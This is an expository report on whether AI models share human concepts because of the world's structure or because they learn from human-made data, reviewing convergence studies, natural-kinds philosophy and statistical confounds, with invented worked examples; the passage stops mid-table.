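# Do AI models share human concepts because of the world or because of human-made training data?

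## What convergence claims say and how shared data could explain them

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using examples until the program does a task well, such as predicting the next word of a text, naming the object in a photograph or choosing a move in a game. Although nobody specifies how the network should organise what it learns, researchers who examine trained networks often find an organisation that people recognise. For example, pictures of dogs produce internal activity similar to that for wolves and very different from that for trucks. Researchers have found comparable organisation in networks that different groups trained separately, and in recordings from human brains.

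A convergence claim is the claim that separately trained systems, including humans, tend to develop similar representations of the world. The best-known version, from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), is that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. Some researchers go further and infer that the distinctions people and machines share exist in the world itself.

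Most of these networks, however, learned from human-made data, meaning text, labels, captions and photographs whose content or selection reflects human concepts and interests. A network could pick up human concepts from this data, whatever the world is like. Statisticians call such data a confound, a second cause that could produce the observed result without the cause under test.

### Representations, similarity and probes

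A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a model or a brain produces for an input, written as a list of numbers. Suppose two small networks each receive three photographs and produce the following lists (the numbers are invented).

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 5) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Wolf | (2, 5) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Truck | (9, 1) | (6, 0, 0) |

We can compare these lists by looking at the distances between inputs within each network. Comparing them number by number wouldn't work, because network A produces two numbers and network B three, and nothing ties the first number in A to the first number in B. In network A, the dog is 1.0 from the wolf, the wolf is 8.1 from the truck, and the dog is 8.9 from the truck. In network B, the same three distances are 1.0, 7.3 and 7.8. The order is the same and the proportions are close, so the two networks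 have high representational similarity, which means that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other.

Real studies do this with many more inputs and much longer lists. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers derive a kernel from each of two networks and check how well the kernels correspond across all pairs of inputs. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs. To compare a network with people, researchers replace the other network with people's ratings of how alike things are, or with recordings of their brain activity. Brain studies often use the encoding score, which is the correlation between measured brain activity and a linear prediction of it from the model's activity. Much of the literature calls all of this "alignment", a word that means something else in AI safety.

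A narrower method uses a probe, a simple model that a researcher trains to read one chosen concept from a network's internal activity. In network A, subtracting the first number from the second gives 4 for the dog, 3 for the wolf and −8 for the truck, so the rule "positive means animal" works as a probe for *animal*. But a straight line can split three points in any way if they do not all lie on one line, so a probe that puts the dog and the truck on one side and the wolf on the other would do equally well on these pictures. Careful researchers therefore test a probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. Even if the probe succeeds on those inputs, we learn only about the concept that the researcher chose to look for.

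Similarity scores also do not establish what a representation stands for. Landau and Keren discuss what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog also correlates with a certain pattern of light on the retina, and a horse may trigger it in poor light. Correlation alone does not settle which of these the state represents. In the example above, the first number in network B might track wheels, metal, or the road behind the truck, and the distances would be the same in each case. Landau and Keren conclude that similarity scores are compatible with a fairly weak claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They think researchers would need to find out what the rest of the network does with a given state to support a stronger claim.

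### Natural joints and natural abstractions

The idea that the world has its own divisions is old. In *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Plato has Socrates praise the skill of dividing things by classes "where the natural joints are", rather than breaking the parts as a bad carver does. Philosophers now mostly discuss this idea under the heading of natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. All samples of zinc form a natural kind, while Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar form an arbitrary grouping. Altars, culinary vegetables and cars manufactured in Germany are three groupings that fall somewhere in between, because each serves a human purpose.

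A natural kind should support induction, so that what a chemist learns from a few samples of zinc holds for the next sample. Some philosophers also require sharp boundaries between kinds, which the chemical elements have. A chlorine nucleus has seventeen protons and an argon nucleus has eighteen, and no nucleus can fall between them. Jade is a weaker candidate, because the name covers two distinct minerals, though people may think it is one. A concept can evidently be familiar, useful and widely shared without matching a natural kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* reserves the word "category" for the concept and "kind" for the grouping in the world. Convergence research measures agreement between concepts, so showing that those concepts match natural kinds takes a further argument.

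The philosopher W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" offers an evolutionary explanation of why human concepts might follow divisions in nature. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine counts a sense of similarity among "man's animal endowments" and suggests that natural selection produced it, insofar as it fits regularities in nature and so leads to successful expectations. The fit is imperfect. People have a strong sense that things of the same colour are alike, but science finds no deep similarity among them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of Quine. Quine expected each science to replace the inherited sense of similarity with something more specific. Zoologists, for instance, can compare animals by how recently they shared an ancestor. On this view, everyday human concepts partly reflect the world and partly reflect what served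 one species well enough, and a machine that reproduces them reproduces both parts.

Conventionalists deny that any classification reflects divisions in nature, so they consider a botanist's scheme no more correct than a cook's. The philosopher John Dupré takes a position between theirs and the view that nature has joints. His "promiscuous realism" holds that kinds are real but that there are countless legitimate ways of sorting the world into them. For example, calla lilies and canna lilies are lilies in ordinary speech, but botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré thinks both ways of sorting reflect something real in the plants, and that our interests decide which one we use.

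*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test that makes this middle position more precise. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, each showing a pattern of black and white bars with a different amount of random noise. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves nothing. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it.

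This test doesn't depend on who is looking, but whether someone notices a pattern does. If someone replaces each group of four dots in the same string with a single character, a reader would struggle to tell the result from a random series, even though no information is lost. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily perceive patterns that we miss, and that these patterns "would be there all along". If this is right, agreement between a machine and a person could show that they have found the same real pattern and still leave open whether a machine with other interests would have found a different one. Shared interests would partly explain the agreement, and human-made data is an obvious way for a machine to acquire human interests.

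The version of the joints idea that AI researchers discuss most comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world's structure leads many different kinds of mind to the same high-level concepts. Its core is a statement about information at a distance. Take a physical system X with an enormous number of details, and some other system Y far away from it. For most systems, Wentworth proposes, there is a short summary f(X) that contains everything in X that bears on Y. In symbols,

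P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that anyone who knows the summary gains nothing about Y from the remaining details. A gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs a single number, the angle of rotation. A gas works in the same way. If balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, then the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos magnifies the slightest uncertainty about positions and speeds until no usable information about them remains. An observer who wants to predict something about the box from outside will therefore need energy, number and volume, more or less whatever the purpose of the prediction.

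Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that such short summaries exist for most physical systems. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries. One can accept that the summaries exist and still doubt that words like "tree" or "car" name them. Wentworth presented the hypothesis as untested and said researchers lacked the tools to test it. The proposed test of convergence was to train a predictor in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions inside the predictor. The training data would include no human text or photographs.

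A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* stated the confound directly, observing that a model which learns to predict English captions for pictures has an incentive to divide up the pictures using English-language abstractions. The commenter saw this as good news, since it would make human concepts easier to find inside the model. They also distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that short summaries suffice for prediction, from a "unique" one, that each phenomenon has a single natural summary. The success of science supports the useful version, but rival scientific schools and cultural differences count against the unique one. Another commenter thought the hypothesis much more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

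In reply, Wentworth concedes that needs and surroundings affect which abstractions a mind uses. Prehistoric islanders near the equator, for example, would have had no concept of snow. But Wentworth claims that the available abstractions are approximately discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have concepts that differ by a tiny amount. The evidence offered is that one person can work out what another means by a word from a manageable number of examples, which would be impossible if every conceivable grouping were a candidate. This is a reasonable argument that something narrows the candidates. It is less clear that the world does, since the speakers also share a type of brain and often a culture.

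### From agreement to the world, premise by premise

The inference from shared concepts to natural joints can be laid out as follows.

1. Neural networks and people represent many of the same things in similar ways.
2. So much agreement is not an accident and must have a cause.
3. The best explanation is the structure of the world, about which both networks and people have learned.
4. Therefore the concepts that networks and people share follow natural joints.

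The premise that AI models share human concepts has to be tested by measurement. Because it concerns people as well as networks, agreement among networks is not enough to establish it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many networks could share a representation that no human can interpret.

Models may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained copies with random settings resembled one another more than the trained models did. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design. The paper attributes the convergence that remains after training to shared design and shared data statistics, and denies that it is evidence of a common model of reality. The control is valuable, but that conclusion seems to me too strong, because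 the world may partly shape the statistics of the data.

The same paper mentions that many mammal species have cells in early visual cortex that respond to edges, and attributes this to statistical properties that all natural images share. These cells arose without captions or labels, although mammals do inherit a common body plan, the biological counterpart of a shared network design.

The argument depends most on the premise that a shared world best explains the convergence. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) is a recent example of this reasoning. Language models trained on different languages arrive at shared structure, and the paper suggests that people in different cultures likewise arrive at shared concepts because they all learn in a shared world. For example, many cultures may share the concept of a parent because they have similar family structures.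 But families are part of the *human* world, and humans wrote the text in all of those languages, so common authorship predicts the same result as a common environment.

*Representing Beauty* (2025) argues against the suggestion that networks agree only because they have similar datasets or designs. It cites neuroscience evidence that networks also resemble human brains, which share neither the dataset nor the design. But the networks' data came from human brains, so the brain is not a separate learner with its own independent data. We would expect the two to match if the networks had learned from people.

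Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 265) illustrates this kind of mistake. Someone checks a remembered train time by picturing the page of the timetable, but the picture cannot confirm the memory if it is itself open to doubt. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its story is true, and remarks that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The extra copies are evidence that the press printed the same words each time. Similarly, agreement between people and many networks trained on human data is evidence that training recovers human concepts reliably. Testing whether those concepts reflect the world requires evidence that does not come from human data.

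There are at least three causal routes to a high similarity score, and all of them can operate at once. On the direct route, the model learns the world's structure from observations, much as people did. On the human route, the world (together with human needs, bodies and history) shapes human concepts, human concepts shape the data, and the data shapes the model. On the design route, the networks' common construction or features of the test push the score up, and the result would be similar whatever the training data contained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that similar representations may ultimately come from structure in the data. It also remarks that studying the structure of language data may teach us about ourselves, since that data comes directly from humans. Such study may also teach us about the world, but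 only indirectly, through human concepts.

### Where people enter

Human concepts can get into a result at more points than the phrase "training data" suggests.

- Text. Writers have already chosen which things deserve a word and which differences deserve a mention. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) notes that patterns of word use offer language models an alternative route to human semantic structure.
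- Labels and captions. A list of categories settles in advance which differences the network must respect and which it may ignore.
- Photographs. People point cameras at faces, pets and meals, and tend to put the interesting object in the middle. Self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts or matches parts of its own input, does away with the labels but leaves the photographer's choices in place.
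- The choice of dataset. Somebody decides which sources to include and what to filter out.
- Test items. A researcher who tests with dogs, wolves and trucks has picked things that people already tell apart.
- The concepts probed for. Researchers build probes for concepts they have, and a concept for which nobody has a name is likely to escape notice.
- Model design. Engineers choose the architecture and the training objective, and keep the ones that do well on tasks people care about.

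*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and its inputs, so the model alone is unlikely to fully explain a similarity score. Two networks might agree closely on dogs and trucks but disagree about textures of gravel, and a test made up of named objects would show only the agreement. Probes have a similar bias. If a network has a hundred concepts, ten of them human, a researcher who looks for those ten will correctly find them all but learn nothing about the other ninety. This problem remains even when the network is trained without human data.

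It is also not always obvious what counts as removing human data. A camera that records a city street without a human operator still records lanes, doors and traffic lights, which people built to suit their own concepts. One commenter on Wentworth's post made the general point that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it is then needed to predict what happens far away. For example, even an observer with no interest in traffic would benefit from learning what a red light is.

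### How much the confound costs

Bayes' rule gives a way to see how far shared data weakens the inference. Let J be the hypothesis that some particular human concept follows a natural joint, and S the observation that a network represents it much as people do. The rule says

P(J | S) = P(S | J) P(J) / [P(S | J) P(J) + P(S | not J) P(not J)].

Every number that follows is invented. Suppose that before looking at any network one gives J a probability of 0.5. A network trained on human data will probably show the similarity in either case. If the concept follows a joint, let the probability of similarity be 0.9. If it does not, the network can still pick the concept up from what people wrote and photographed, so let the probability be 0.85. Then

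P(J | S) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425) ≈ 0.51.

The observation has moved the probability by about one percentage point. Now take a network whose training data owes nothing to people. It may fail to find a joint that exists, because its data is too narrow or its task does not call for the concept, so let the probability of similarity given J be 0.7. If there is no joint, a match would have to come from shared design or from luck, and 0.1 seems a fair figure. Then

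P(J | S) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875.

The network without human data matches people less often, but a match from it is much stronger evidence for J. The strength of that evidence depends on the probability of a match if J is true divided by its probability if J is false. This ratio is about 1.06 for the network with human data and 7 for the one without. A failure to match is also more informative in the network without human data, where it would lower the probability of J to 0.25, compared with 0.4 in the network with human data.

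When several networks trained on human data match human concepts, each match after the first adds very little evidence, because the networks learned from overlapping collections of human-made text and pictures. If ten matches were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, together they would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.64. Ten matches from networks with overlapping training data would raise it by much less.

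The figure of 0.1 may also be too low, because shared network design, or a test built around human categories, could make a match fairly likely even without a joint. If that probability were 0.5, the result for the network without human data would fall from 0.875 to about 0.58. Excluding human data from training is therefore of limited use when the network's design or the test would produce a match anyway.

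None of this is evidence against natural joints. In the example with human data, the probability went up slightly. The world also shapes human-made data. If Quine was right that selection favoured a sense of similarity that fits nature's regularities, then people's words and photographs carry much information about joints, and a network may learn true divisions more quickly from them. *Representing Beauty* suggests this when it describes human influence on the data as a quicker path to universal representations. But a network would learn concepts that follow no joint, such as jade or the culinary vegetable, in the same way, and its resemblance to us would look the same in both cases.

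## Image models and language models that come to agree

Photographs and sentences have little in common as raw data. If a network trained only on images and a network trained only on text turn out to be similar, the similarity must come from something behind both kinds of data, and an obvious candidate is the world they describe. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by four researchers at MIT, makes this argument, and much of the later work on convergence responds to it.

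### Counting shared neighbours

The MIT researchers first compared 78 image models that differed in design, training task and training data. They tested each model on 19 standard classification tasks, then passed 1,000 photographs through every model and compared the resulting representations. The models that performed well on many tasks had very similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

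Their measure of similarity counts shared neighbours. For each photograph, they listed the ten others nearest to it in one model and the ten nearest to it in the other, and worked out what fraction of the ten appeared on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all the photographs. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in model A, and there are n inputs, then

score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

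The score is 1 when two models give every input the same neighbours. With k neighbours per input and n inputs, unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among roughly a thousand inputs.

This score ignores distant pairs and how far apart the neighbours are. The researchers thought the precise similarity of two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, might not matter. They had also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that uses all the pairwise similarities, but it showed only a very weak trend.

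To compare image models with language models, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to the image models and the captions to the language models. If one item is a lighthouse, for example, they found the ten pictures closest to the lighthouse picture in the image model and the ten captions closest to the lighthouse caption in the language model. The score counts how many Wikipedia items appear in both sets of ten. Nobody knew in advance which layers to compare, so the researchers tried every pairing of a layer from one model with a layer from the other and kept the highest score.

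The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image models. Better image models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures paired with captions, had the closest match, but the match weakened after further training on image labels. In a separate test, more detailed captions also made the match closer.

Even so, the scores reached only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. That is about sixteen times what chance would produce, so the overlap needs explaining, but it is far from a common representation. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

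### What later tests left standing

A set of 1,024 items is small enough to make two models look more alike than they are. If it contains only two cars, each model will probably pick the second car as a neighbour of the first, whatever else it has learned about cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models can pick different but still sensible neighbours when there are millions of items. The image model may pick a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that mentions the same make of car.

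Koepke and colleagues measured this effect with one image model and one language model. The score was 0.135 with 1,024 items and fell to 0.008 when they drew neighbours from 15 million. Scores for pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed much higher on the larger sets, between 0.35 and 0.62. The image–language score was stable when the researchers always compared the nearest one per cent of the set. They conclude that image models and language models agree about broad categories but organise the details differently. They add that the broad agreement is "expected from overlapping internet data", which is the confound this report examines.

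They also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. Contrary to the original trend, newer models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge were no more similar to the image models. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two statistical reasons why larger networks can also score higher. Measures such as CKA give unrelated representations higher scores when those representations are longer lists of numbers, and larger models use longer lists. Larger models also have more layers, so a researcher who keeps the best match among all pairs of layers has more chances of finding a high score by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues reran the whole comparison many times with the captions shuffled so that they no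 longer matched the pictures, and counted only the part of the real score above what shuffled data would usually produce.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement of items.

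Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) have since replied to both papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that comparing the ten nearest neighbours is a stricter test in a larger set, because the ten are much closer together. The fall that Koepke and colleagues reported is therefore at least partly a change of scale. This affects their conclusion less than it might seem to, because they too describe the larger sets as a finer test, and pairs of models of the same kind did much better on it.

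The reply to Gröger and colleagues is stronger. Shi and colleagues found that correcting the best score among all layers can remove or reverse a real trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. When they compared only the middle layers, or only the last layers, the trend kept its direction in all four families they examined. They conclude that the question of convergence in overall arrangement "remains open".

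*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had already questioned whether the surviving agreement was purely local. It linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and found that better models shared more of these links. Exact distances agreed much less. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour score.

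An explanation has to account for why image models and language models place many of the same things in the same broad groups, and why better language models agreed with image models more, at least up to a point. Nobody has observed their representations matching in every detail, so a complete match doesn't need explaining.

### How much comes from the design of the networks

Shared design is one possible cause that involves neither the world nor human data. The clearest evidence is that untrained language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* resembled one another more than trained ones did. Across 800 reasoning problems, the untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained models. On a neighbour score, the figures were 0.592 and 0.435. The untrained models were all transformers (the standard design for language models) and were given the same problems.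 Two problems with similar wording will probably produce similar activity in any such network, whatever its settings.

Shared design is a serious rival explanation when two language models agree, but a weaker one when a language model agrees with an image model, as in the Wikipedia comparison. The two models receive different inputs, and nothing in the design of either connects a picture of a lighthouse with the word "lighthouse". Two untrained networks could still agree slightly, for example because dark pictures often have captions about night. But it is hard to see how design alone could produce agreement that increases as language models get better at predicting text.

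*Convergence Without Understanding* also found that language models resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830). If models converge because they are modelling the world more accurately, we would expect more similarity on the problems they get right. The paper suggests that on hard problems the networks spread their attention evenly over the text, which makes their internal activity more uniform. Mathematics problems were an exception, as models were more similar on the easier ones. These results compare language models on particular problems, so they don't directly contradict a trend across models of different ability, but they do show that models can be very similar even when they fail.

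### Three pressures towards a common solution

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes three reasons why training might push networks together.

- Many tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Training on more tasks, or on more varied data, therefore leaves networks less room to differ.
- Capacity. If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to reach it.
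- Simplicity. Two networks could give the same answers by different internal routes, but deep networks tend to find simple solutions. The paper suggests that this tendency grows with size, which would narrow the choice further.

These three pressures are plausible reasons to expect a common solution, but they don't settle which problem it solves. If the tasks are to name the objects that people name and predict the sentences that people write, the pressures would lead networks towards whatever representation serves those tasks best. That representation might follow divisions that exist in nature, or it might follow human interests where the two differ.

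The paper argues that a representation of reality is useful for many tasks at once. It acknowledges that a system with a narrow purpose, such as keeping a car in its lane, might do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. For general systems, it gives a mathematical argument that the solution they share represents the world.

### The theorem, step by step

The argument concerns an idealised world of separate events that occur in sequence. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns each event into a sentence. These observations are one-to-one, which means that an event always gives the same image and the same sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence.

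The argument begins with how often things occur together. Let P(a, b) be the probability that observations a and b occur close together in time, and let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each by itself. Their pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a and b are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is zero. If they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the PMI is the logarithm of 4, which is 2 bits in base 2.

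A contrastive learner is a network that learns by telling genuine pairs of observations from random ones. The observations in a genuine pair occurred close together, while those in a random pair were drawn independently. If the learner sees equal numbers of both, the odds that a pair (a, b) is genuine are P(a, b) to P(a)P(b). The logarithm of these odds is PMI(a, b), so a perfect learner has to compute the PMI.

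The learner does this by giving each observation a list of numbers, f(a), and combining two lists into a single number with the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Training therefore pushes the lists towards

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c,

where c is a constant. The paper shows that, under a mild condition on how smoothly the probabilities vary, some set of lists satisfies this equation exactly. The dot product is also the measure of similarity between representations. After enough training, then, two observations are similar in the network to the extent that they occur together more often than chance.

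The last step uses the one-to-one assumption. If every event has its own image, replacing events with images relabels them without changing their probabilities. The PMI of two images therefore equals the PMI of the two events behind them, and the same holds for the corresponding sentences. So a learner that has seen only the images and a learner that has seen only the sentences arrive at the same similarities.

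The proof is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. Real images and captions do not match one-to-one, since "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs and one photograph has many correct descriptions. Some information also exists in only one medium. The paper's examples are the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may not convey, and the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. Koepke and colleagues relaxed the one-to-one assumption by using several captions for each image, or several images for each caption, and the neighbour score fell. They attribute this fall to a limitation of the score, so it is not good evidence that the models diverge.

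The learning method matters too. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two contrastive learners with different training objectives come to agree on which pairs are closer together than others, but not on the distances. The MIT researchers describe their result as one candidate for what networks converge on. They test it on colours, which the next section covers.

### One lake, sampled in two ways

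Even if every condition held, the theorem would not separate the influence of the world from that of human-made data. Its probabilities measure how often things occur together in the training data. In the idealised case where the learner observes every event, these match the frequencies in the world, but real networks learn from events that somebody chose to photograph or write about.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that herons visit a lake regardless of the weather. An automatic camera there takes 10,000 pictures at regular intervals. A photographer at the same lake, who finds herons in fog especially beautiful, photographs half of the moments when there is a heron in fog and one in twenty of all other moments.

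| Pictures | Heron in fog | Heron, no fog | Fog, no heron | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic camera | 200 | 800 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 10,000 |
| Photographer | 100 | 40 | 90 | 360 | 590 |

Of the automatic camera's 10,000 pictures, 1,000 show a heron and 2,000 show fog. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both in 1,000 × 2,000 / 10,000 = 200 pictures, and we find both in 200. The PMI of heron and fog is therefore log₂(200/200) = 0.

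Of the photographer's 590 pictures, 140 show a heron and 190 show fog. By chance, we would expect 140 × 190 / 590 ≈ 45 pictures to show both, but 100 do. The PMI is log₂(100/45) ≈ 1.15 bits. The lake and the period are the same, but herons and fog now appear to go together.

Suppose the photographer also writes a caption for each picture. An image learner trained on the 590 pictures and a text learner trained on the 590 captions would both arrive at a PMI of 1.15, and the theorem predicts this agreement. But the connection they learned reflects the photographer's taste. A learner trained on the automatic camera's pictures would arrive at a different PMI, which would be correct for the lake.

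Not every preference has this effect. Suppose instead that the photographer takes pictures of one in a hundred ordinary moments, is ten times as likely to photograph a moment with a heron and five times as likely to photograph one with fog, and that these preferences multiply. They would then photograph 72 moments with neither, 80 with only a heron, 90 with only fog, and 100 with both. Of these 342 pictures, 180 include a heron and 190 include fog, so we would expect 180 × 190 / 342 = 100 to include both by chance. The PMI is still zero, although herons and fog are far more common in the pictures than at the lake. In the photographer's case, the false connection comes from an interest in the *combination*. People often have such interests, for example when they take wedding photographs.

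Unlike the two learners at the lake, most image models and language models don't learn from matching pictures and captions. Still, the people who take photographs and the people who write text belong to the same societies and care about many of the same combinations. But writers tend to leave out what every reader already knows, while a camera records it anyway. Human selection could therefore produce disagreement as well as agreement between image models and language models.

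The automatic camera's data also depends on human choices, since somebody chose the lake, the direction of the camera and the interval between pictures. It is therefore too simple to call that data "the world" and the photographer's data a distortion. Pictures from a camera in a desert would show no connection between herons and anything else. Frequencies always depend on where and when one counts, so the claim that networks converge on *the* statistics of reality must specify which places and times to include. For networks trained on human-made data, what people paid attention to has already determined this.

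The paper nearly acknowledges this in a footnote, which says that an "event" may be only a label that connects observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, the theorem is about the structure of the data, whatever produced it. Landau and Keren similarly distinguish a modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a stronger one, that they are uncovering the structure of reality. They think the paper invites the stronger reading by comparing its hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories approach the truth. The theorem supports only the modest version, and in the lake example the photographer is part of what generates the observations.

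### Models that share a human environment

The MIT researchers mention another way people could produce the convergence. AI researchers often aim, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform as humans do. This could lead to human-like representations "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". Designs that run well on existing hardware also have an advantage, which makes successful models more alike. The researchers call this sociological bias and list it among the limitations, but don't estimate its size.

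*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of influence the main explanation. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and that matters to it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but cannot see red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose Umwelt depends on their design, training data and objectives. They hypothesize that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, so two systems will have similar representations where their circumstances overlap.

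On this account, the networks in convergence studies resemble both one another and people because they all share a human-centred Umwelt. Human choices shaped the networks' photographs, categories and training methods, as the previous section described, and common network designs borrow features from human vision. Bosch and colleagues argue that researchers have found one cluster of similar systems and have not yet looked far outside it.

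The two hypotheses differ most clearly in how they explain disagreement between systems. If there is one best representation of the world, differences should be errors that shrink as the systems improve. If representations depend on circumstances, some differences should be systematic and useful. Bosch and colleagues give many examples of useful differences among animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Most image models trained in the usual way rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape.

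These examples count against the claim that all systems converge, but less clearly against *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which restricts its claim to systems that have enough capacity, learn from rich data and perform many tasks. A mantis shrimp hardly fits that description. Bosch and colleagues anticipate this answer and predict that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not develop human representations, because it would still have a bee's body and needs. That seems likely, but nobody has done the experiment, and the prediction follows from their hypothesis rather than being evidence for it.

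### What a realist can reply

Realists in this debate hold that the world has a structure of its own and that successful minds discover it. Their simplest argument is that one world explains why many separately trained systems agree, whereas the alternative needs a list of overlapping circumstances. Bosch and colleagues grant that the realist explanation is parsimonious. But for image and language models, the overlapping circumstances are not an extra assumption, because we already know that people took the pictures and wrote the text. The realist explanation therefore adds a second cause to a known one.

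A better reply is that the human environment is itself part of the world. Bosch and colleagues say that image models and language models are similar because both must represent the same "coarse-grained causal structure" to perform well. A realist can accept this, because although human purposes may determine which parts of the causal structure a network needs, the structure itself comes from the world. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations might be common to all animals. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation provide different information, but each can reveal that a solid object is in the way. The remaining dispute is about how many human concepts are like *solid object*, which any moving creature would need, and how many are like *wedding cake*, which depends on human customs.

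*Representing Beauty* infers a stronger form of realism, in which beauty has a basis in the form of things and is more than a social convention. It compared several image models, one of them trained without captions, on photographs that an existing dataset classed as beautiful, ordinary or unattractive. The models agreed more closely about the beautiful ones. But beauty is one of the main reasons people take and keep photographs. Models trained on human photographs have probably seen many more pictures composed like the beautiful ones, and familiar inputs may well produce more consistent representations. People's choices about what to photograph could therefore explain the agreement.

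Bosch and colleagues recommend separating these explanations by testing networks whose data, designs and objectives differ much more from ours, including networks that use senses such as smell and echolocation. Networks trained on satellite images (discussed in a later section) are a modest step in that direction. If such networks failed to match people, that would count against the claim of a single best representation, unless its defenders could show that the networks were too small or their data too poor.

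A match would be harder to interpret, because the Umwelt hypothesis could also explain it. Bosch and colleagues say that any universal representations would result from overlapping circumstances, and one can nearly always find some overlap between two systems afterwards. In a fair test, the designers would state before the comparison which circumstances the network shares with people and which concepts those circumstances should produce. A match on a concept outside that list would then support the realist.

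## Colour and the senses in models that have only read text

The influence of human-made data is clearest in language models that learn from text alone, because people wrote nearly all of that text. These models have never received light, sound or smell in any form. If they still represent colours much as people see them, they must have learned to do so from words.

### How words can place orange between red and yellow

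Some sentences state the arrangement of colours outright, such as a painting guide's instruction to mix red and yellow to get orange. But a model can also learn it from ordinary sentences that never compare colours, because words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* gives the example of "whale" and "dolphin", which often occur near "ocean" and "sea" but rarely near "balcony".

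Suppose we count how often each colour word occurs near three other words, per thousand uses (the numbers are invented).

| Colour word | Near "blood" | Near "sunset" | Near "lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Orange | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Yellow | 0 | 5 | 8 |

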